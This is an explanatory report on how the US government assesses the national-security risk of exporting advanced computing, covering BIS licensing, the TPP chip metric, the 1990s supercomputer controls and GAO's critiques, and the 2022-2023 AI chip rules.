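# How Governments Assess the National-Security Risk of Foreign Access to Advanced Computing

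## What has to be estimated, and who estimates it

Export controls are rules that require government permission before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain places or buyers, or be used for certain purposes. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Fast computers have long counted as dual-use. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from buying the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), most of which the American company Nvidia designs. The official reason is national security. A hostile state with enough computing power, or "compute", might design better weapons, find targets faster or break into more networks. Compute is measured by the number and speed of the chips available, whether owned or rented.

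The risk of foreign access to an AI chip is hard to judge from the chip alone. A missile engine has few uses, but the same AI chip can rank products for a shopping site or train a model to recognize ships. Governments therefore have to estimate who will use the compute, for what, and what difference it will make. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers controls on dual-use goods, does most of that work.

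### How a licence gets decided

An export licence is government permission to send a stated quantity of a particular item to a named buyer for a stated use. According to the National Law Review, an application identifies the exporter, the item and its value, and the end user and what it does. It also states the intended use, often with a signed certificate. For advanced AI chips, the exporter must also attach a purchase order and calculate the shipment's total performance, under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces as of August 2026. BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order.

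*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the export regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out how license applications are reviewed. BIS examines the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days it must decide the application, return it, ask the applicant for more information or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a statutory and regulatory basis, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

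If the departments disagree, the file goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A dissenting department can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and from there to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs. Both decide by majority vote. The last appeal is to the President. The whole process has a 90-day limit, which excludes time spent on certain steps, such as a check on the buyer before licensing.

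Any of the three departments may review any application, but Energy is concerned mainly with nuclear proliferation, Defense with national security and regional stability, and State with a longer list that includes both of Defense's concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the full control-list entry for AI chips, which gives regional stability as the main reason for control. Chip applications therefore mainly concern Defense and State.

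In practice, these departments have less influence than the regulation suggests. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that reviewers lacked ready access to BIS's reports on foreign buyers. The reports are kept on a separate classified site, and Energy officials do not always know when a report exists. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to start the dispute process, where more information comes out. Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said that the conditions repeated existing assurances or were irrelevant to the transaction.

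Political appointees have become more involved in individual licensing cases. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report, describes how Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. Earlier holders of the post rarely weighed in on single applications. According to Marine Link, BIS took 38 days on average to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and denied 2% of 37,943 applications. It approved 85% and presumably returned most of the rest without a decision, which is the third possible outcome. The low denial rate is a poor measure of strictness, since exporters seldom apply for licences they expect to be denied.

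Licensing officers work within rules that other people may have written. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the bureau's November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI under a recent executive order.) The Treasury has no standing role in the licensing procedure. Outsiders can rarely check licensing or rule-making decisions against the evidence behind them. Even the basic licence figures for AI chips going to China became public only in November 2026, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to release them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast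 Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

### Two tests in one law

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811) has eleven paragraphs, some of which set aims that can conflict.

The opening paragraph allows controls on items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, where the result would be detrimental to US national security. Nearly the same phrase appeared in the U.S. Congress's *Export Administration Act of 1979*. To justify a control, the contribution must be military, significant and harmful to the United States. The government may use controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. The next paragraph lists more specific purposes, including keeping items out of threatening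 military programmes and preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States.

Paragraph 3 states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. The paragraph concerns American strength, and its operative part limits controls by requiring officials to keep evaluating how they affect US leadership and competitiveness, and to avoid harming either. But a government can widen a lead by advancing faster or by holding the other side back, and Section 4812, which lists the President's duties, covers both. The President must maintain US leadership and must also protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers of technology, particularly to countries that may pose a significant threat.

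An official can therefore defend refusing a sale on the ground that the chips would add significantly to a foreign military's abilities, or on the ground that they would help a rival's technology sector catch up. The second ground requires no link to any weapon. Paragraph 11 permits the use of these powers only in furtherance of all the preceding objectives, so nobody has to say which ground a decision rests on. That makes the evidence harder to judge, because the two grounds need different evidence.

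### Three aims and what each would have to measure

The military-use aim is to keep compute out of identifiable military work such as weapons design, targeting or cyber operations. Controls on particular buyers and uses fit this aim. To know whether the controls are effective, analysts need to find out which institutes do the military work, how much compute each job takes and where else those institutes could get compute.

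The technology-lead aim is to keep a rival's whole AI sector behind one's own, whoever the buyer is, so it leads to limits on what an entire country may buy. Governments pursuing it need national estimates of how much compute each side has, how far additional compute improves its AI models, and how soon the rival's own chipmakers will fill the gap. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that a recent change in US rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This ratio compares single chips, so a full estimate would also need the number of chips on each side.

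Supporters of a technology lead usually argue that armies borrow from civilian industry, so a general lead in AI will eventually become a lead in weapons. This argument has considerable merit, since a company's model for writing software can also help an intelligence service write malicious code. But it depends on how much civilian advances strengthen the armed forces, which somebody has to estimate separately. Official texts tend not to address this step. BIS's October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) ties advanced chips to China's "goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States", a phrase that fits either the aim of keeping a general technology lead or the aim of keeping a military one.

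Some people would restrict compute for another reason, to slow the advance of AI itself, at home, abroad or both, usually to gain time for safety work. That aim requires measuring the pace of the whole field and limiting total compute, including domestic compute. If Nvidia sells a California laboratory the chips it may not sell in Shenzhen, the world's total stays the same. The 2018 Act's statement of policy does not include this aim, and its paragraph on leadership supports the opposite one.

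### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

Before estimating any harm BIS needs a yardstick that tells it which chips to look at. In the 1990s it used MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which the government abandoned in 2006 because, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains, it did not separate cheap commodity machines well enough from specialised ones. For AI chips BIS now uses total processing performance, or TPP:

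TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic calculation in the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, so the formula's 2 × MacTOPS equals the trillions of operations per second (teraFLOPS or TOPS) on a product's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. A chip can process more short numbers per second than long ones, and multiplying by bit length adjusts for this. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800, the main threshold in the present control list.

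If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The calculation must also use the chip's speed on "dense" matrices. Manufacturers often advertise a faster speed, which some chips reach by skipping zeros in suitably arranged data, a feature called sparsity.

For example, Nvidia lists its H100 chip, from 2022, at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers, both with sparsity. Without sparsity the values are half as large, according to *H100*, the University of Tübingen's guide for users of its machines. This gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. The H100 thus has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

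Because TPP uses only a chip's highest score across number formats, it measures AI arithmetic and would be a poor guide to how much a chip helps with older kinds of weapons modelling. Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, for which NVIDIA lists at most 67 teraFLOPS on the H100. That gives a score of 4,288 (67 × 64), which alone would put the H100 under the 4,800 line.

### From a sale to a harm

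To judge whether a chip sale would damage national security, a government has to make several separate estimates. The first is how much of the computing power would reach the adversary's military. All of it would if the buyer is a declared military one, but for a commercial buyer the amount depends on what work the company does for the state and on diversion, which is the transfer of a controlled item to an unauthorised buyer, place or use. BIS can send officials to check on a buyer before licensing or after delivery, but GAO counted only 1,509 such checks in 2023, about one for every 25 applications.

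Chips are useless without data, software and people. For example, a navy that wants a model to recognise submarines by their sound needs recordings of submarines, which chip exporters cannot supply. So analysts must also judge how much of the compute the military could use.

The next thing to estimate is the ability a country would gain from access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names several harms, including better weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". To turn such a list into an estimate, someone has to work out how many months sooner a weapon would be ready, or how many more intrusions a cyber unit could carry out. They then have to weigh that gain against the forces and defences on the other side, since faster targeting does little for an army that is short of missiles.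 A threat assessment is an estimate of what a named country could do with an item and how that would harm the security of the country making the estimate.

Assessors must compare all of this with what would happen without the sale. The adversary may already own chips, make its own or buy them from a third country. Specialists use the term "foreign availability" for the extent to which a country refused an item could still get an equivalent from its own makers or other suppliers. The 2018 Act states that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective for items widely available abroad.

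The gain from a sale can be written compactly. Let *N* be the number of chips sold, *s* the share that reaches military work, *B* the equivalent number of chips that the military would have had anyway, and *u* the fraction of its chips that it can keep usefully busy. If *f* turns working chips into military ability, the sale adds

*f*(*u*(*B* + *sN*)) − *f*(*uB*).

Exporters know *N*. Intelligence agencies may have a fair idea of *s* and *B*. The function *f* is the hardest to estimate because it differs from one military task to another.

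The final estimate is the cost of the control itself, including lost sales, the research those sales would have funded, and delay. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, American exporters said that licence reviews were taking longer and that they could find out less about where an application stood. US chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship to allies such as Canada and Japan, according to figures from their trade association published in Transport Topics. The Act requires full consideration of economic effects, but it also lets BIS issue rules without advance notice or public comment, which removes the usual opportunity to test a cost estimate. In a typical example, a November 2025 Federal Register rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, BIS relied on that exemption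 and prepared no analysis of the effect on small businesses.

The licensing regulation covers only the beginning of this chain. It directs BIS to consider the item, the use, the parties and the intelligence about them, but does not call for it to estimate the military balance or foreign availability. The people who write the rules will mostly be the ones to make those estimates, if anyone does.

### A laboratory and a company

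Suppose a military laboratory in a rival state orders 400 H100s and an internet company in the same state orders 100,000. The figures in this example are invented, except for the chip's TPP, but the company's order is realistic in size. BIS approved 150,000 AI chips for the Chinese company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

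The laboratory wants to train a model that finds warships in satellite images, which takes 720,000 chip-hours. It already has domestic chips equal to 100 H100s, and enough staff and data to keep three-quarters of its chips busy. If BIS refuses the sale, 75 working chips supply 1,800 chip-hours a day and the job takes 400 days. If BIS allows it, 375 working chips supply 9,000 chip-hours a day and the job takes 80 days. For the company's order, the table is calculated as if the laboratory can buy nothing directly and gets only what the company passes on.

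| | Laboratory's order | Company's order |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400 | 100,000 |
| Combined TPP | 6.3 million | 1.58 billion |
| Share reaching the laboratory | 100% | uncertain: 0.1% to 1% |
| Chips reaching the laboratory | 400 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Days to train the model if the sale goes ahead | 80 | 200 down to 36 |
| Days to train the model if BIS refuses | 400 | 400 |
| Sales lost by refusing, at $30,000 a chip | $12 million | $3 billion |

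The case for refusing the laboratory, a 320-day delay at a cost of $12 million, assumes that the laboratory cannot get chips elsewhere. If it could get 300 H100s another way, equal to 0.3% of the company's order, the job would take 100 days without the sale, and refusal would delay it by only 20 days. A limit on quantity would not help much either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a former exemption for small orders, let a single eligible buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, more than four times what the laboratory wants.

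The laboratory needs only a few hundred chips, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that only a ban on sales to the whole country can keep so few chips out of military hands. Others reply that a few hundred chips will get through even such a ban, so it would impose the full commercial cost without keeping them from the military. Who is right depends on *B*, on how much the military can obtain despite the ban, and on whether its other projects need far more compute than this one.

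On the military-use aim, the case against the company's order depends on the share that reaches the laboratory. Once that share passes 0.4%, the sale helps the ship model as much as selling to the laboratory directly. Refusing the order would delay the model by between 200 and 364 days but cost 250 times as much as refusing the laboratory. Officials have no good way to tell in advance whether the share will be 0.1% or 1%. They cannot settle the question by finding the company on an official list of military companies, such as the Pentagon list that now includes Tencent and Alibaba, because the list does not state how much of a company's compute is used for military work.

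That share does not matter for the technology-lead aim. If the company already has the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and its largest American competitor has 600,000, the sale cuts the American advantage from twelve to one to four to one, even if the military never uses the chips. The laboratory's 400 chips would barely change that ratio, so an official who cared only about the lead could allow them. For the slowing aim, the outcome depends on what Nvidia does with the 100,000 chips after a refusal. If the American competitor buys them, its advantage grows to fourteen to one and the world has as much compute as if the sale had gone through.

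## Supercomputers in the 1990s: thresholds raised without a threat assessment

Through most of the Cold War, the United States required official approval for nearly every computer sold to a communist country. That was practical while fast computers were few, large and expensive. In the 1980s personal computers spread too widely for anyone to track, and in 1985 the Commerce Department stopped requiring approval for the first of them. By the early 1990s some office workstations were fast enough to count legally as supercomputers. When the Clinton administration reviewed the controls in 1995, they applied to machines above 1,500 MTOPS. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the resulting study, took about three months and proposed a method for setting a new limit.

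### A limit between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions for computer controls to make sense. Some important military problems must need fast computers, hostile countries must have the skill to work on those problems, and officials and sellers must be able to keep track of the machines. The need to track machines sets a lower bound on the control threshold, because controlling a computer that anyone can get achieves nothing. The military need sets an upper bound, because a threshold above the speed a weapons programme needs would leave the computers for that programme uncontrolled.

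The lower bound was the speed of the fastest "uncontrollable" computer, meaning one that government and industry could not track at a tolerable cost. Six features affected that cost:

- size, since a small machine is easy to move and needs no special room
- age, since owners resell old machines and makers lose sight of them
- scalability, the ease with which an owner can add processors
- the number in use, with tracking becoming hard somewhere between 200 and several thousand
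- sales through dealers, which leave no single company with a full record
- the price of the cheapest version, since many university and company departments can buy a machine that costs less than about half a million dollars

Silicon Graphics machines had most of these features. Several thousand were in use, sold through a large network of dealers. In 1994 the company's PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of eighteen. A buyer could therefore start with a small machine below the limit and add processors later without the maker's knowledge. The study assumed that a model can no longer be controlled about two years after it goes on sale. On that basis, it put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

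To set the upper bound, the researchers needed to know the slowest computer on which each military programme could still do useful work. The machine in use is a poor guide, because engineers take the fastest they can get. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189 MTOPS mainframe, but its senior scientists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. The researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed the people behind a small fraction of them. Most of the applications needed less speed than the lower bound, so export controls could no longer protect them. Above that bound, one group of research and design jobs, including sonar development and some radar imaging, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, at about 10,000 MTOPS, consisted of military operations such as battlefield surveillance, weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship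 missiles.

This left room for a limit between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. A limit near 4,200 would cover everything officials could control, but would soon be out of date. One near 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up very few additional programmes. Goodman and colleagues saw little reason to go higher in the near term. A limit above 10,000, for example, would release machines that any country with test data could use to simulate nuclear blasts.

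None of these figures depends on what a foreign military could do, because the programmes behind the upper bound were all American. The study included a table roughly indicating selected countries' skills, but left the judgement about hostile countries to foreign-policy officials and the intelligence agencies.

### Four tiers and a Russian laboratory

In January 1996 the administration set a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. It also sorted countries into four tiers by level of concern. BIS took the same approach to AI chips in 2025, using three tiers.

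| Tier | Countries | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | No licence needed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and above 2,000 for military buyers or weapons programmes |
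| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

Officials classified each country by six criteria: its weapons programmes and other threats, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, its own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. These criteria help to decide how far to trust a country, but not what a faster computer would add to its forces. Officials also could not explain to GAO (then the General Accounting Office) why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the threshold for military buyers. The Stanford study had already classed computers well above that speed as uncontrollable.

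The new rules made exporters, rather than the government, responsible for deciding whether a Chinese or Russian customer for a machine between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS was military, and therefore whether to apply for a licence. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell military customers from civilian ones, particularly in China. Approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports grew rapidly. By September 1997 American companies had shipped 77 of these machines to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

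Seventeen computers also went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The 1996 rules had kept a lower limit for such buyers, but the limit could work only if the seller recognised the buyer and applied for a licence. In July 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million.

Inspections after delivery offered limited protection. American officials could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but staff at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that users could easily conceal what they were running on it. China had allowed no such inspections before June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

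### The missing evidence

In September 1998 GAO reported to the Senate on the basis for the 1996 decision. It found that the Stanford study had called computers uncontrollable without adequate evidence. Goodman and his co-authors had judged the cost of tracking machines intolerable but had not calculated it, and had assumed that some machines leaked to hostile countries but had not measured how many. When GAO asked, government agencies produced no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American computer in violation of the controls.

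GAO also concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and their only global competitors were three Japanese companies. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. Chinese machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and Indian ones at about 2,000, and an Energy Department official said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000.

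Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. It argued that officials should consider whether a buyer could get a fast computer from any source, including the many American machines already in use around the world. This was a better way to estimate what refusing an export would achieve, since a smuggled American machine is as useful to a weapons laboratory as a Japanese one. But it required evidence of how easily unauthorized buyers could get those machines, and Commerce supplied none. It claimed that the installed base might run into the millions, without documents to support the figure.

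The evidence on military effects was even weaker. Commerce and Defense had asked the Stanford team to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers, but the principal author told GAO that this was impossible because the US government did not collect the data systematically. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either because, according to a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, nobody had given it that task.

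Defense later objected that it had "considered" the risks in 1995, but it gave GAO no new document to show this. The National Security Council refused to let GAO see the data and analyses behind the final decision, so GAO may have missed some relevant work. Still, Defense officials had told GAO that nobody made a threat assessment in 1995.

Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered some of the necessary information on how countries of concern could use computers to design nuclear weapons and improve them without test explosions. The Commerce Department said policymakers had not received it before they changed the controls.

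### Why test data mattered as much as speed

In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security directed the Energy and Defense Departments to assess how computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would help tier 3 countries. Energy finished its study in June 1998, two and a half years after the rules had changed. The study came much closer to a threat assessment than anything that informed the 1996 decision, because it estimated what the computers would add to the nuclear programmes of named countries.

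According to GAO's summary of the findings, the effect depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. According to the earlier Stanford work, no computer of the time could run a weapons design program based only on fundamental physics. Designers relied partly on models fitted to measurements from real explosions, so a faster computer was most useful to a country that had such measurements. The first American bombs had needed only mechanical calculators. For more advanced designs, Goodman and colleagues judged that a country would need at least 1,500 MTOPS and its own tests, and that without test data even the fastest computers available would probably not be enough.

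Energy's analysts expected China's programme to gain the most from fast computers, particularly under a ban on all nuclear tests. China had test data, and under a ban it would have to rely on simulation to go further. Fast computers would help Russia less because it had so much testing experience, although they could increase its confidence in its stockpile's reliability. India and Pakistan had set off nuclear devices in May 1998, a month before the study was finished, and could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country building its first weapons would probably manage only simple designs, for which a personal computer was adequate.

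A single speed limit fits these results badly. A 3,000 MTOPS computer would do little for a new nuclear state, and it would help India more after its tests than before them. Some speeds useful to India and Pakistan were also below 2,000 MTOPS, where the speed limits required no licence even for a military buyer. Officials could still block a sale to a weapons programme under separate powers, but only if they learned of it.

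The Energy study covered only nuclear weapons, and according to GAO, it ranked the countries without estimating how much time or how many tests a computer would save. Commerce said people within the Energy Department disagreed about how much fast computers contributed, though GAO found no dissent in the official study. The Defense Department had not finished its assessment by September 1998, partly because it had waited until July for information from Commerce.

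Espionage complicated the estimate for China. The House Select Committee (1999), which investigated China's acquisition of American military technology, reported that China had stolen design information on two American warheads, the W-70 and the W-88. It warned that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help China use this information without further physical tests. But the committee also said the "precise utility" of such machines for this work was unclear, and it did not establish how large the harm might be.

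### Section 1211 and the economic argument

Congress had already passed a law requiring the missing threat assessment. Section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

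The President also had to send Congress a report before raising the limits. It had to address how far computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries, describe all their potential uses of military significance, and assess how those uses would affect US national security. This covers much of what a government needs to estimate for any sale.

The first report came in July 1999, when President Clinton raised the tier 3 limits to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones. GAO found that the report covered availability and military uses but not the effect on national security. The White House wrote that the armed forces use computers of all speeds for virtually all military applications, so no limit could separate military machines from harmless ones. It accepted that computers in the new range could help with advanced aircraft design, submarine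 detection and radar, and that these uses would justify controls if the machines were less widely available. But it did not estimate what China or Russia might gain or mention the previous year's Energy study.

The report instead made the economic argument that the American armed forces depended on the commercial computer industry, which had to keep its share of the world market to stay ahead in technology. If strict controls drove customers to foreign suppliers, the industry would fall behind and the armed forces would suffer. In this argument, keeping a technological lead was a reason to sell computers abroad, though governments have since used the same aim to justify refusing sales.

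Commerce and Defense told GAO that the health of the computer industry was the most serious national-security issue. GAO agreed that it mattered, but pointed out that the law called for an assessment of foreign military uses. The argument also depends on how much business the controls put at risk. Tier 3 countries bought only about 6% of American exports of fast computers between January 1996 and September 1997, and the White House gave no evidence that licensing was a significant burden.

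GAO could not check the claim that the computers were uncontrollable, because nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS was the expected speed of a computer with eight Intel processors of a type due in mid-2000. Defense said that manufacturers would produce millions of four- and eight-processor systems, but an industry study it had used estimated sales in 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems. Buyers still needed the manufacturer's help to add processors. When GAO recommended that Commerce define its terms, Commerce answered that the terms required judgement.

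By August 1999 the government had approved 4,092 fast computers for tier 3 countries since the law passed, 1,924 of them for China. Only 141 had needed the kind of licence that suggested a military or other sensitive user, and 79 of those were for India. Commerce called this count misleading, and it is certainly rough, since a licence requirement shows only that somebody suspected a sensitive use.

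### How clusters defeated the measure

MTOPS rated one computer at a time. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to share a job. Each machine can fall below the limit and need no licence, while the cluster far exceeds it. In August 2000 the President raised the limit for all tier 3 buyers, civilian and military, to 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processor that year ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so twenty of them would add up to about 70,000. In December GAO reported that people had already built clusters of about that power from readily available parts.

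Adding up the performance of a cluster's computers overstates what the cluster can do for many jobs. When computers break a code by trying every possible key, each can test its share of the keys independently. But in a weather forecast, conditions in one area affect the next, so the computers must keep exchanging results and may spend much of their time waiting for the network. For this reason, Goodman and colleagues did not use clusters to set their lower bound in 1995, although they judged that clusters or networks could handle about two-thirds of the research and development programmes they examined. Clusters were also too bulky, power-hungry and sensitive to vibration for many uses on aircraft and ships.

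Even for single computers, the measure had become unreliable. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored delays such as fetching data from memory. Government, industry and academic experts found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Commerce's technical advisers examined three replacements, but none solved the problem of clusters.

GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective, and Commerce and Defense generally accepted its findings on clusters and MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". The White House had discussed clustering in its reports to Congress in 2000 but not disclosed that existing clusters exceeded the new limits. GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to find a better system. Commerce and Defense replied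 that they were already studying the problem, but gave GAO no evidence of a systematic study.

### "More than computer hardware"

In the 2000 reports, the White House also argued that military applications required more than computer hardware. It said that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with such applications, so there was little danger that they would use fast computers for military purposes. Commerce had similarly told GAO in 1998 that computers were not a "choke point" for military production.

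The general claim is well supported. Building a stealth aircraft depends more on advanced materials than on computing, as the F-117A suggests, and the Energy study found that nuclear designers needed test data as well as fast computers. But the claim is weakest for the countries that worried Washington most. The White House acknowledged that Russia and China had the expertise to use fast computers in developing submarines and advanced aircraft, yet it did not estimate what they would gain from faster ones. It did not discuss India, although GAO had identified Indian organisations that used fast computers for military work.

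The White House had relied on a second Stanford study, commissioned by Defense and Commerce. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) set out to test whether the three conditions from 1995 still held. They asked the US security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes but received few answers, so their study could not support the statement that most countries posed little danger.

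The 1998 study identified 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found only 22 applications in the President's August 2000 report, although the law required the report to include all of them. Even the full list would have been only a rough guide to the danger, because an application that had run on a 25,000 MTOPS computer might also run on a slower one.

### 190,000 MTOPS

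In January 2001 the limit for tier 3 countries rose to 85,000 MTOPS. GAO found that the White House now recognised the effect of clustering, but had again failed to address all military uses and how they affected national security. A year later President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1993 limit.

The latest increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. They described China as the important long-term market and warned that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed the same. GAO contacted all ten companies that the White House had named as makers of the new servers and found that only one, Unisys, was producing them in May 2002. Commerce could have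 checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign availability, but senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

Defense officials told GAO that the market and what the administration believed it could control, rather than military uses, had determined the new limit. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. The White House again argued that such machines would be of little or no value to countries without the necessary experience, and again did not discuss their value to China and Russia.

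In 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers examine likely gaps in their programme. Another government assessment that year found that fast computers would make foreign weapons programmes harder to monitor, because the computers can replace live weapons tests and other activities that intelligence agencies watch for.

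The State Department admitted that the President's justification had gaps, but argued that clustering had made it impossible to control fast computers effectively. GAO disagreed, citing the Defense Department's October 2001 conclusion that a cluster could not match the capabilities of a stand-alone high-performance computer. GAO also warned that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy machines that they had struggled to build.

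This warning seems to conflict with GAO's conclusion in 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective. The two can both be right if clusters were good enough for some military jobs but not others. In that case, the right limit depended on which jobs China and Russia were trying to do and how fast a computer each job required. GAO had recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department find this out, but the department had not done so by August 2002.

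## The October 2022 controls: from military buyers to a whole country

In the 2010s the US government tried to keep computing power from China's armed forces mainly by restricting sales to the organisations that served them. BIS put those organisations on its Entity List, a public list of foreign buyers who need a licence for American goods that others can buy without one. In 2015 it listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. US officials believed both machines were used for nuclear weapons work. The first Trump administration listed more companies, including the telecoms maker Huawei, in what the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* calls an "actor-based approach".

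On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from restricting particular organisations to restricting China as a whole. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send an advanced AI chip, or a computer containing one, to any buyer in China. Officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise.

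Besides finished chips, the rule required a licence for many other parts if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would meet the 64-bit threshold. Other provisions restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. BIS also claimed authority over foreign-made chips if their makers had used certain American technology, software or equipment.

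### How the thresholds changed in 2023

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The performance threshold was a score of 4,800, calculated with a forerunner of the TPP formula. BIS and an industry association told GAO that some companies responded by designing chips that fell just short of the thresholds.

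In October 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-rate test, as the National Law Review noted, although one of BIS's replies to public comments in the same document states that the test remains. In its place BIS added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rule worked like this:

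| TPP | Performance density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

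Chips made for other purposes, such as gaming, stayed free of the control below 4,800 and could use the notification procedure above it.

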